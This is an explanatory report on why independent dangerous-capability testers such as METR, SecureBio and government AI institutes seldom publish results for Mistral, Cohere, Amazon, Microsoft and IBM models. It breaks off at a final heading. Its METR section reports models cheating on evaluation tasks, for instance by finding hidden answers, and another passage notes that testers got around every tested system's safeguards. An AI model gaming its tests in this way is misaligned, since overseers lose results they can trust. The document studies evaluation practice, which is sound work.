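# Why independent dangerous capability tests rarely cover Mistral, Cohere, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM models

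## Which developers are meant, and what are dangerous capability tests?

A dangerous capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. These tests usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability to carry out long technical projects, such as AI research, without supervision. AI developers run many of the tests themselves, and a few independent testers outside those companies run their own. They include METR, a non-profit in California that measures how well models work on their own; SecureBio, an American non-profit concerned with biological threats; and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

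Most published independent testing covers frontier models, the most capable models at a given date, which come mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Mistral, Cohere, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM also build general-purpose models, but independent testers seldom name them in published results.

### The five developers

Mistral is a Paris company whose flagship model, Mistral Large 4, went into public preview on October 6, 2026. Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’* (2026) reports that the model has one trillion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training, and that Mistral trained it from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips. Only 49 billion of the parameters are active at a time, a design called mixture-of-experts that keeps running costs down. Mistral planned roughly three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities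 before publishing the weights, the file of trained parameters. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) dates that release to October 29. Mistral also continued training the model during those three weeks, so the downloadable version differs from the preview, and results from early in the testing period may not apply to it.

Cohere, in Toronto, sells mainly to businesses and governments. It released its flagship model, Command A+, on May 20, 2026, with 218 billion parameters, 25 billion of them active. Cohere (2026) describes it as the company's most powerful language model yet and says it can run on as few as two H100 chips, a modest amount of hardware for a company. Anyone can download the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. Cohere has also signed an agreement with the German developer Aleph Alpha that, according to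 Cohere, gives the partnership headquarters in Berlin and Toronto.

Amazon's models carried the name Nova until recently, and most discussion of the company's safety testing still uses that name. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, released Nova 2 Lite and a preview of Nova 2 Pro on December 2, 2025, through Bedrock, its service for renting models (AWS, *Announcing Amazon Nova 2 foundation models now available in Amazon Bedrock*, 2025). By July 30, 2026, Amazon was retiring most of the line, including Nova Premier, to concentrate on a single frontier model (Constantin, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, 2026). AWS's documentation page *Nova Premier* gives September 14, 2026 as that model's end date. Nova's replacement is Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released with open weights on December 1, 2026. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and handles text but not images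 (Cornelißen, *Amazon Ergo*, 2026). The weights are on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, under a licence that Amazon wrote itself.

Microsoft's main model is harder to identify because the company has two families of models and no obvious flagship. Phi is a series of small models with downloadable weights; Phi-4, from December 2024, has 14 billion parameters. MAI is the newer and more ambitious family. A Chinese account of a Business Insider story, 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), describes MAI-Base-2, which Microsoft announced on October 15, 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active, and when announced had only just finished pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) followed on November 17. gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches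 seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026) lists mostly specialised products, such as MAI Code 2 for programming, MAI Cyber 2 Flash for security work and MAI Image 2.7 for pictures. MAI-Base-2 is therefore the closest to a flagship. Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, counts Microsoft among the builders of closed models, which customers use through the company's services without receiving the weights.

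IBM makes Granite, a family of fairly small models for business use. It released Granite 4.0 in October 2025 with downloadable weights under the Apache 2.0 license. The largest model in that release, Granite 4.0 H-Small, has 32 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active. IBM updates the family often, so a newer version may have superseded Granite 4.0 by late 2026.

### Why "mid-tier" describes the models

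A mid-tier developer here means a Western company of any size whose own general-purpose models trail the leading ones. Amazon, for example, expects to spend $220 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to Herrera, who describes its main role in AI so far as running data centres for companies such as Anthropic. Amazon also sells those companies' models to its customers. One day after Ergo came out, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) announced that customers could run Anthropic's Claude models inside their own data centres. Microsoft similarly offers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud and uses them in its own Copilot products. An independent test of Claude or GPT therefore covers some of the strongest models that Amazon and Microsoft sell, but not the models they build themselves.

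Cornelißen, citing The Register, writes that Amazon executive Peter DeSantis concedes that the company's Ergo model falls short of the best closed models. On Amazon's internal test of very long tasks, Ergo scored 20.5, Mistral Large 4 scored 7.5 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. The gap is much smaller on some public coding tests.

Microsoft's place in this group is less certain. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told staff in October that MAI-Base-2 outperformed the pretrained model underneath OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter of the computing power to train. The comparison was private and covered unfinished models, using tests of how well they predict patterns in information, and OpenAI has since moved on to the GPT-6 generation. But if finished products confirm the claim, Microsoft will not belong in this group for long.

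Nvidia fits the same description, even though its chips train and run many of the industry's models. It publishes open-weight models under the name Nemotron. In Amazon's comparison, Nemotron 3 Ultra solved 3.7% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a coding test on which Ergo solved 74.2%. Amazon ran that test itself, and such a low score may partly reflect a poor match between the model and the test software. The description also fits other Western firms that make their money elsewhere in the industry and train their own models on the side. Chinese developers such as Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, fall outside the term, although theirs are the open-weight models that Amazon and Mistral mainly compare their own with.

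### What a dangerous capability test measures

The simplest form of test is a set of questions on hazardous subjects, with known answers. It is cheap to run, but a model that answers correctly may still be of little use to someone working in a laboratory. A second form gives the model tools and a goal, such as breaking into a deliberately vulnerable computer, and records whether it succeeds. The most expensive form is an uplift study, in which one group of people attempts a task with the model's help and another attempts it with ordinary resources such as a search engine. Uplift is the difference between the groups' results. It comes closest to measuring what matters, which is how much the model adds to what a malicious person could already do.

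All three depend on elicitation, the prompting, tooling and tuning that bring out a model's full ability. A tester who gives a model a clumsy prompt, too little time or no tools will record a low score that reflects the test setup more than the model's ability. A high score is therefore good evidence that the ability exists, while the strength of a low score as evidence depends on how good the elicitation was.

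Capability also differs from safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving harmful help. Mistral's announcement of the Large 4 weights includes a figure for each. The model scored 51% on the firm Artificial Analysis's cyber index, which measures whether a model can find, reproduce and patch software vulnerabilities. In Mistral's own measurements, it refused an average of 96.6% of malicious cyber requests. That refusal rate reflects how the model responds when asked directly, and it offers limited reassurance for an open-weight model because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

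### Who runs the test

In a developer's own test, the company's staff choose the tasks, do the elicitation and write up the result. They have better access than anyone else, including to unreleased versions of the model and versions without refusal training. They also have a commercial interest in the outcome, and outsiders can rarely repeat the work.

In an outside review, the developer runs the tests, and the reviewer reads its methods, results and sometimes its raw records to judge whether the conclusions follow. METR did this in 2025 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, examining how OpenAI had tried to elicit the models' most dangerous capabilities. Such a review can expose a weak argument or a missing experiment, but it depends on what the company chooses to share and cannot show what the reviewer would have found with different tasks.

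In an independent test, someone other than the developer controls the tasks, the elicitation and the scoring. The tester may get early access by agreement, pay for the public service like any customer, or download the weights. Mistral Large 4, Command A+, Granite and Phi are all downloadable, so a tester with enough hardware can test them without the developer's cooperation.

The name of a test does not show who ran it. A company can run a public benchmark that SecureBio or METR designed, but the result is still the company's own test. Scores can differ depending on who runs the test, even on an ordinary benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets tasks in a computer's command line, Mistral reports 41% for Mistral Large 4, on a chart labelled as coming from an Artificial Analysis index. Amazon ran the same benchmark for its Ergo announcement and got 30.1% for Mistral's model. The difference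 might come from the software around the model, the amount of reasoning allowed, or an earlier version of the weights. A reader who compared scores from different testers could therefore draw a false conclusion about the models. A test series is meant to prevent this by having a single tester apply one set of tests in the same way to many models over time. A developer missing from the series may still have published scores, but readers cannot confidently compare them with the leaders' scores.

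### The tests by name

The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and partner organisations published in 2025, has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, such as what went wrong with a cell culture and what to change. The questions draw on practical knowledge that textbooks mostly leave out. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions within their own specialities, so a model can score well below 50% and still outperform most specialists.

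WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a 2024 set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It is called a proxy because it leaves out the most sensitive material and tests related knowledge instead. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. A high score shows that a model has relevant knowledge, but not that it can build anything.

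Cybench, published by Stanford University researchers in 2024, contains 40 tasks from professional "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants break into a system to find a hidden string of text. The model works in a command line and can run programs. Cybench measures each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took, which ranged from a few minutes to more than a day.

RE-Bench is METR's test of AI research engineering, also from 2024. It has seven open-ended problems, such as making machine-learning code run faster. METR compared models with human experts who had eight hours for each attempt. The worry is that a model able to do this work could speed up the development of more capable models, perhaps so much that developers couldn't make them safe in time.

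METR's time horizon, which it introduced in 2025, condenses results on many tasks into one figure. It is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR first establishes how long skilled people need for each task, most of which involve software. It then has the model attempt every task and fits a curve to the successes and failures. The curve has an S shape when task length is on a logarithmic scale, and one way to write it is

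P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, k sets how steeply the curve falls, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives exactly one half.

A hypothetical model might solve 80% of the tasks that take an expert 15 minutes, 67% of the 30-minute tasks, 33% of the two-hour tasks and 20% of the four-hour tasks. A curve with k = 1 and h = 60 minutes passes through all four points. It crosses 50% at one hour, so the model's time horizon is one hour, even though no task in the set took an expert that long. At 80% reliability, its horizon is only 15 minutes.

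The hour refers to the human's working time, and the model may finish in five minutes or run all night. The figure indicates how large a task a model can complete alone, which is relevant to both cyberattacks and automated research, but it doesn't measure a particular danger as a virology score does. It is least certain for the strongest models, because locating the curve's midpoint requires some failures, and a model that solves nearly every task in the set has very few.

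## Where do these developers appear in the independent record?

No model from Mistral, Cohere, Amazon, Microsoft or IBM appears in METR's list of evaluation reports or its log of time horizon measurements. SecureBio has published results for three Mistral models, but they measure how often the models refuse dangerous requests, not what they can do. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes its main findings without linking them to particular developers, so those findings don't show whether it has tested models from any of the five.

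### Tests of how well models work alone

METR's evaluation reports describe how it tested particular models. The list of these reports that accompanies METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* had 15 entries on November 20, 2026, the oldest from March 2023. Nine reports cover OpenAI models and five cover Anthropic models, with two counted in both groups. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen.

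METR labels the three reports on Chinese models, published between February and June 2025, "No company involvement" and the other twelve "Partnership". The three reports show that METR sometimes tests models without the developer's help.

Google, Meta and xAI have no entry on the list either, so the gap is not limited to mid-tier developers. xAI is missing even though it has given METR access to its models. New entries have also become rare. METR published nine reports in 2025 but only two in 2026 up to November 20, on GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were released without one.

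The time horizon log covers more developers. In the version of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* online on August 13, 2026, the log ran from March 2025 to May 8, 2026. In that period, METR added models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, but none from Mistral, Cohere, Amazon, Microsoft or IBM. Some of the added models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, were open-weight and trailed the leading models at the time.

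METR warns readers not to treat its time-horizon measurements as a complete record of the most capable models, and gives Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as examples of recent models without a figure. Readers can still guess roughly where those three stand because METR has measured earlier models from the same companies. It has no earlier measurements for the five developers. METR put GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, using more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, but its data can't show whether Amazon's or Mistral's best model at that time would have managed two hours or twenty minutes.

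METR also ran two risk assessment exercises with AI companies in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The second ran from August to October. On December 5, 2026, METR's home page listed those four companies and Amazon as past partners in piloting such assessments, without giving a date for Amazon's participation. Mistral, Cohere, Microsoft and IBM were not on the list. METR has separately reviewed data from Amazon's own tests.

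### Tests of biological knowledge and skill

SecureBio launched a public dashboard in 2026 with all its scores for AI models. SecureBio says the dashboard covers nine model companies, more than three years and over a dozen measures, including the Virology Capabilities Test. It runs every test with the same process and settings, so a score for a Mistral or Amazon model would be directly comparable with the leaders' scores.

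SecureBio did not name the nine companies when it announced the dashboard, but its other publications narrow the possibilities. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark included in the dashboard, tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Moonshot. Meta and xAI are probably there too, which would bring the total to seven, because *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) lists them with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as companies that have cited SecureBio's tests in their own safety documents. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), SecureBio's benchmark for refusals, tested models from those seven companies and from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral.

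If the dashboard's nine developers come from the same ten, only one is missing, so Mistral has a good chance of being included. This is an inference from overlapping lists, and the nine may include a company that SecureBio tested for some other purpose. Cohere, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM are not among the developers in any of the three publications, so there is little reason to expect scores for them on the dashboard.

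ABC-Bench is an example of the kind of evidence missing for these developers. It gives a model software tools and three tasks related to laboratory work: designing DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence, disguising fragments so that a supplier's safety screening misses them, and writing code for a robot that handles liquids. Liu and colleagues also paid biologists to attempt the same tasks, for 175 hours in total. Every model that answered did better than the median biologist, including the open-weight models Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, so the result was not limited to the strongest closed models. The published results do not show whether Mistral's or Amazon's models can do the same.

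The leading developers' models also get closer attention before release. SecureBio had access to two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026, with the filters for biological content switched off. It ran its question sets and agent tests, and three biologists spent about 22 hours questioning the models by hand. The later version scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the experts' average, and outscored every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio says it has carried out several such assessments, and the two it names are both of OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

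### Tests by governments

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) summarises two years of work on more than 30 systems, covering biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, autonomy and safeguards. The institute pooled the results and said it did not intend to compare specific models or developers. It concentrated on frontier models released between 2022 and October 2025, but also tested open models where they helped show how capabilities spread. The open models could include some from Mistral, Cohere, IBM or Microsoft's Phi family.

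The institute could test these developers' models without the results showing in many of its charts. Those charts use a line for the best result so far, which rises only when a newly tested model beats every earlier one. If the best earlier model had solved 40% of a set of tasks and a Mistral model then solved 30%, the line would stay at 40% and the chart would not show the Mistral result.

The headline figures have the same limitation, because they describe only the best models at each date and don't show how far behind the others were. In late 2023 the most advanced models succeeded less than 5% of the time at software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40% of the time. However, the institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, and that finding would apply to any mid-tier model among the 30.

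Cohere has the most visible connection with the institute. In *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), the institute's director writes that it deepened its work with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under wider agreements between those companies and the UK government. All the agreements include a commitment to work with the institute. This makes a test of a Cohere model more plausible, but it is not evidence that one took place. Beaumont names only OpenAI and Anthropic when he describes specific tests of biological safeguards.

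The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has also published results for named models. In late 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with the UK institute. In 2025 it compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. As in METR's reports, the named models came from the leading American companies and a Chinese competitor.

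Mistral appears in a joint exercise by several governments' institutes, which belong to an international network that has organised shared tests since November 2024. The first was a pilot using Meta's Llama 3.1. Singapore's institute led the second exercise, published in June 2025, in which participants tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. They used prompts in ten languages to see whether the models' safeguards held up outside English, on subjects such as privacy, violent crime and attempts to talk a model out of its refusals. The exercise did not measure whether either model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network.

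France and Canada took part in that exercise. Their institutes are the natural government testers for Mistral and Cohere, but neither had a public test series of its own by then. A third exercise later in 2025 covered AI agents, including their use in cyberattacks. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests consistently, so the exercise provided little information about particular developers.

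### Tests of refusals

Mistral's clearest named results are in BioTIER. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts, of which 398 are requests for information that a model should withhold from ordinary users and 144 are about harmless biology or borderline subjects. Between April and July 2026, Marshall and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models. Three smaller AI models then voted on whether each answer contained the requested information. If it did, the answer counted as a failure to refuse, even if it came with warnings.

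The three Mistral models, Large 3, Medium 3.1 and Medium 3.5, refused between 9.1% and 10.2% of the 398 high-risk prompts. Refusal rates across all the models tested ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused 47.1%, the highest rate among open-weight models, so open weights alone don't explain Mistral's low rates. Mistral's models, like most others, answered almost all of the harmless prompts.

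These results don't show that Mistral's models are dangerous. BioTIER counts any answer that contains the kind of information requested, whether or not the information is correct or would work in a laboratory, so a weak model that answers everything badly would get the same score as a strong one that answers everything well. Marshall and colleagues treat the score as an upper limit on how much information a user could obtain and make no claim about uplift. They also asked only single questions in English and didn't try to get around refusals.

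Refusal rates can also change quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the high-risk prompts in May and 73.5% in July, after Google added filters to the model's API. SecureBio plans to update the public tracker described in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* as new models come out. The Mistral figures apply to the versions available in the spring and early summer of 2026. The BioTIER paper has no result for Mistral Large 4, which came out later.

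Amazon has a named result in a separate benchmark. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, argue that a refusal rate alone ranks models wrongly on biological research prompts. Their benchmark also scores how well a model separates dangerous requests from legitimate ones:

J = (share of dangerous prompts refused) − (share of benign prompts refused)

A model scores 1 if it refuses every dangerous prompt and no benign ones, and 0 if it refuses everything or nothing. Amazon's Nova Pro scored 0.09 and Mistral Large 3 scored 0.01, and both refused almost no prompts outright. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of prompts outright but also scored 0.09, so it was about as poor as Nova Pro at telling dangerous prompts from benign ones. This score is another measure of safeguards, and Nova Pro belongs to the line that Ergo has replaced.

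FORTRESS, which Scale AI published in 2025, covers more subjects, including CBRN weapons, political violence and financial crime. It pairs prompts designed to get harmful help with similar but innocent ones, and scores models on both. A mid-tier model's score would also reflect its safeguards.

A company can also receive a poor safety grade without anyone testing its models for dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks Mistral last and gives failing grades to Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek. The index grades companies and gives credit for outside testing, which helped OpenAI lead the risk assessment category. Mistral's grade may therefore partly reflect the lack of testing, and if so, using the grade as evidence of what an untested model can do would be circular.

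### Coverage by developer

The table shows where each developer appears by name. "Safeguards only" means that the testers measured refusals or similar behaviour and not dangerous capability.

| Series or list | Date of the record | Mistral | Cohere | Amazon | Microsoft | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, model evaluation reports | List as of November 20, 2026 | No | No | No | No | No |
| METR, time horizon log | Log as of August 13, 2026 | No | No | No | No | No |
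| METR, first 2026 risk exercise | February to March 2026 | No | No | No | No | No |
| METR, past partners in risk assessments | Home page as of December 5, 2026 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| SecureBio, dashboard | Launch announcement, 2026 | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Liu and colleagues, ABC-Bench | Paper of June 2026 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Marshall and colleagues, BioTIER | Paper of July 2026 | Three models, safeguards only | No | No | No | No |
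| UK AI Security Institute, pooled results | Report of December 2025 | Unnamed if tested | Unnamed if tested | Unnamed if tested | Unnamed if tested | Unnamed if tested |
| Second joint exercise of government institutes | Report of June 2025 | One model, safeguards only | No | No | No | No |

Other organisations, including Concordia AI in Beijing and the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, also compare many developers' models on risk benchmarks, so the table does not include every existing score.

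### Not tested, unnamed, or reviewed from the developer's data

A model's absence from a tester's results means different things depending on the tester's publishing rules. METR says it publishes any time horizon estimate it can stand behind once the model is public. If a model has been on sale for many months and has no entry, METR most likely never measured it. METR may instead have tried and failed to get a reliable result, or be late in publishing, since weeks or more can pass between starting a measurement and releasing it. SecureBio says its dashboard contains all its scores, so a public model's absence would also suggest that SecureBio had not tested it.

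A developer's absence from the UK institute's pooled results doesn't show that its models went untested. The institute could have tested Command A+'s predecessors, every Mistral model and none of Amazon's, and its charts might look exactly the same. Governments may also hold other results that the public cannot see. Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio has a research contract with CAISI and is part of a contract to supply biological tests to the EU's AI Office, though neither contract shows that anyone has tested the five developers' models.

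Amazon's case is different because METR reviewed tests that Amazon had run itself. This kind of review doesn't produce a score that readers can compare with those of Claude or GPT, and Amazon is still absent from METR's test series.

Microsoft and IBM have no published METR review and no named result in any of the series in the table. METR's publishing rule suggests that it has not measured their models, but the UK institute's results don't show whether that institute has.

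## Why do testers pass these developers over?

Testers have limited staff and give priority to the most advanced models, which leaves little time for less advanced ones. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute both say this in general terms, but neither gives a specific reason for leaving out Mistral, Cohere, Amazon, Microsoft or IBM. A fuller explanation has to come from comparing the testers' stated rules with the models they chose.

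### What testers say about their choices

On its time horizon page, METR says that it has limited capacity and may skip some releases. It tends to prioritize measurements that feed into an assessment of the risks of AI acting autonomously, but it also tests some models to answer a research question or out of curiosity. These criteria don't exclude models that are less capable than the leading ones.

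In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024), the UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, said it could not test every released model, so it chose by estimating how likely each one was to have harmful capabilities. The estimate drew on the computing power used to train the model and on how accessible the model would be. Mistral's and Cohere's models probably rank low on computing power but high on accessibility, because anyone can download them. The institute did not say how it weighed the two measures, and it described both as stand-ins until it had something more rigorous.

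The UK AI Security Institute's later trends report focused more narrowly on frontier models that were also among the most likely to be used in high-stakes settings, and added open models "where relevant". Cohere sells to governments, so its models could meet the high-stakes condition, but they would not count as frontier models. SecureBio does not appear to have published a comparable rule for choosing models.

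### What one METR measurement involves

To measure a model's time horizon, METR first has to get access to the model and learn how it behaves. For an unreleased model, it has to set up access controls and work through faults in an unfamiliar interface. For an open-weight model, it needs a hosting company that runs the model correctly and reliably and keeps none of the data it receives. METR keeps most of its tasks private so that they don't end up in models' training data, which could happen if a host stored them.

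The next step is elicitation. METR tries the model on a small development set of tasks, separate from those used for the final result, to choose a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and carries out its commands) and fix failures caused by the setup. The choice of scaffold can change the result considerably. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports that the model did poorly in the basic scaffold that worked for most frontier models, sometimes repeating the same action many times. It did significantly better in a scaffold called Triframe, which has the model propose several commands, score them and run the one with the highest score.

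METR then runs the model six times on each task in the larger test set, which makes about 1,000 runs. In theory these take a day, but METR often has to restart because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair. Afterwards, it checks that the model was allowed enough tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. It also looks for cheating, such as finding a hidden answer instead of solving the task. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before settling the scores. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

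Cheating by a leading model can make its test result almost meaningless. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

A mid-tier model would probably be easier to measure. In June 2025, METR ran six Chinese models 1,048 times each and found between 2 and 15 cheating attempts per model, none of which earned a full score. Newer models may cheat more often. But METR's current tasks are unreliable only for time horizons above 16 hours, and a model with a horizon of a few hours would be well within that limit.

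### How many models a small team can cover

The number of models a team can measure in a year is roughly

N = s × W / w

where s is the number of measurements it runs at the same time, W is the number of working weeks in the year and w is the number of weeks each model takes. With one measurement at a time and 46 working weeks, a team could cover 46 models at one week each or 23 at two weeks each.

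METR's actual pace was a little slower. It logged 15 new models between July 20, 2025 and May 8, 2026, or about 19 a year, which matches the formula's result for one measurement at a time at nearly two and a half weeks per model. At that pace, measuring one flagship from each of the five developers would take about 12 weeks and make up roughly a quarter of METR's yearly output. METR could do this only by dropping several other models.

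METR used a quicker method for the six Chinese models, spending about one working day per model on elicitation and using a version of the same scaffold for all of them. It warned that a better scaffold might have brought out more ability. A quick test of Amazon's or Mistral's latest model would have the same weakness, but it would give readers a rough figure where they now have none.

The pace depends on more than staff numbers, because time horizons are only part of METR's work. The 25 people METR listed as technical staff in November 2026 also study how to monitor AI systems and assess the risks inside AI companies. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but several give it free tokens, so computing costs are a further limit when a model comes from a company that doesn't. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in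 extra funding in 2026.

METR has since moved further away from measuring individual models. By early 2026 the strongest models could complete nearly all of its tasks, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes the need for much longer ones. These would help METR tell the leading models apart, but a weaker model would fail most of them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June centres on a risk assessment of four companies and describes assessing a whole company at regular intervals as more promising than assessing one model at its release.

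The time horizon log reflects the change. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the log's data file, read on October 6, had no entry later than May 8. METR had therefore added no model from any developer for about five months, and Mistral Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo both came out after that pause began. Most of the recent work listed on METR's home page in early December concerned OpenAI or Anthropic, including tests of how each company monitors its own AI agents.

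### How far capacity explains the gap

Limited capacity also affects coverage of the leading developers, with time horizons missing for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. A missing result for a single release is therefore weak evidence of how important METR thought the model was.

Capacity limits how many models METR measures, but not which ones. Of the 15 models that METR added between July 2025 and May 2026, six came from OpenAI, five from Anthropic, two from Google and one each from xAI and Moonshot. If METR had picked those 15 at random from a pool in which one model in five came from Mistral, Cohere, Amazon, Microsoft or IBM, the chance of picking none of theirs would have been 0.8^15, or about 3.5%. The one-in-five share is an assumption and METR doesn't pick at random, but the result suggests that METR left these developers out as much because of its priorities as because of its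 workload.

### What the DeepSeek and Qwen tests rule out

Testers can evaluate a model without its developer's cooperation. METR tested DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models through another company's servers. In June 2025 it tested four DeepSeek models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

The models didn't need to be leaders either. The table shows the time horizons METR published for the six, with OpenAI's o3 for comparison.

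| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% success | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 2 minutes | 1 to 5 minutes |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5 minutes | 2 to 11 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 minutes | 9 to 35 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 27 minutes | 14 to 51 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 23 minutes | 11 to 42 minutes |
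| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31 minutes | 13 to 64 minutes |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 92 minutes | 46 to 169 minutes |

Qwen2-72B was a year old by then, and its time horizon was less than half that of the original GPT-4 from March 2023. METR still tested it, so lagging behind the leading models can't be enough to exclude Mistral or Amazon.

METR probably tested DeepSeek and Qwen models to find out how quickly Chinese or open-weight models were catching up. In its February 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3, METR concluded that open-weight models had reached the level of the best models from six months earlier, whereas they had previously been significantly further behind. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) placed R1 at roughly the level of the leading models of September 2024. Mistral's open-weight models could have helped answer the same question. METR has not said why it chose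 DeepSeek and Qwen, but they were the more obvious choice for anyone interested in competition between China and the United States.

### Measuring the trend

One explanation is that a tester who wants to know how fast AI is improving needs only the best model at each date. This is well documented for the UK institute, whose trends report tracked the best results and did not aim to compare developers.

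The explanation is only partly right for METR. The data file published with the Chinese results marks 12 of its 22 models as state of the art. The other ten are six Chinese models and four from OpenAI or Anthropic, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. METR has therefore often measured models that it didn't need for the trend in the best results, but none of these ten came from the five developers.

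### Relying on tests of stronger models

Testers may also expect to learn little from a weaker model once they have judged a stronger one safe. Developers and testers reason this way about models from a single company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic still tested Opus 5 before release. In an earlier risk report reviewed by METR (2026), Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model".

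METR has used similar reasoning. It had found that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create certain risks, and in November 2025 it judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be such an improvement. This was partly because the model's architecture, its training incentives and what it could do in its environment had not changed in any important way. METR could use information from OpenAI to make that judgement. It has no such knowledge of how a Mistral or IBM model compares with GPT-5, and another company's model may also have weaker safeguards.

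Testers may skip the five developers because they expect the models to be no more capable than existing ones. This is a plausible inference, but no tester has publicly given it as a reason. In its reports on DeepSeek, METR found no significant evidence that the models had more autonomous ability than existing ones. A tester who expected the same result for Cohere or IBM might decide that the test was not worth two weeks' work. That expectation could be correct, but the tester would have no test result to support it.

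### Early access

Companies that cooperate with METR appear in its reports far more often than companies that don't. Cooperation gives a tester access and information that it can't get as an ordinary customer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model and a "railfree" version, access to the model's unedited reasoning, a guide to setting up its testing software and answers to questions about risk. METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

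METR is open about how much it depends on these relationships. In its first risk assessment exercise of 2026, it let each company withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its private information. It did this partly to keep good working relationships. Another company could therefore have joined and left without appearing on the published list of four participants, although there is no evidence that any of the five did. In its early years, METR had already said that whether it expanded its outside testing would depend partly on companies' willingness to give access.

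Access still doesn't guarantee a published test. xAI and Amazon, for example, are missing from METR's list of model reports. Testers' interest may also lead to access, rather than access leading to tests, because a tester looking for partners will approach the leading companies first. METR's record shows that access and testing are connected, but the claim that mid-tier developers go untested because they don't offer access is an inference. That inference is weakest for open-weight models, which METR can test through any suitable host.

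### National security priorities

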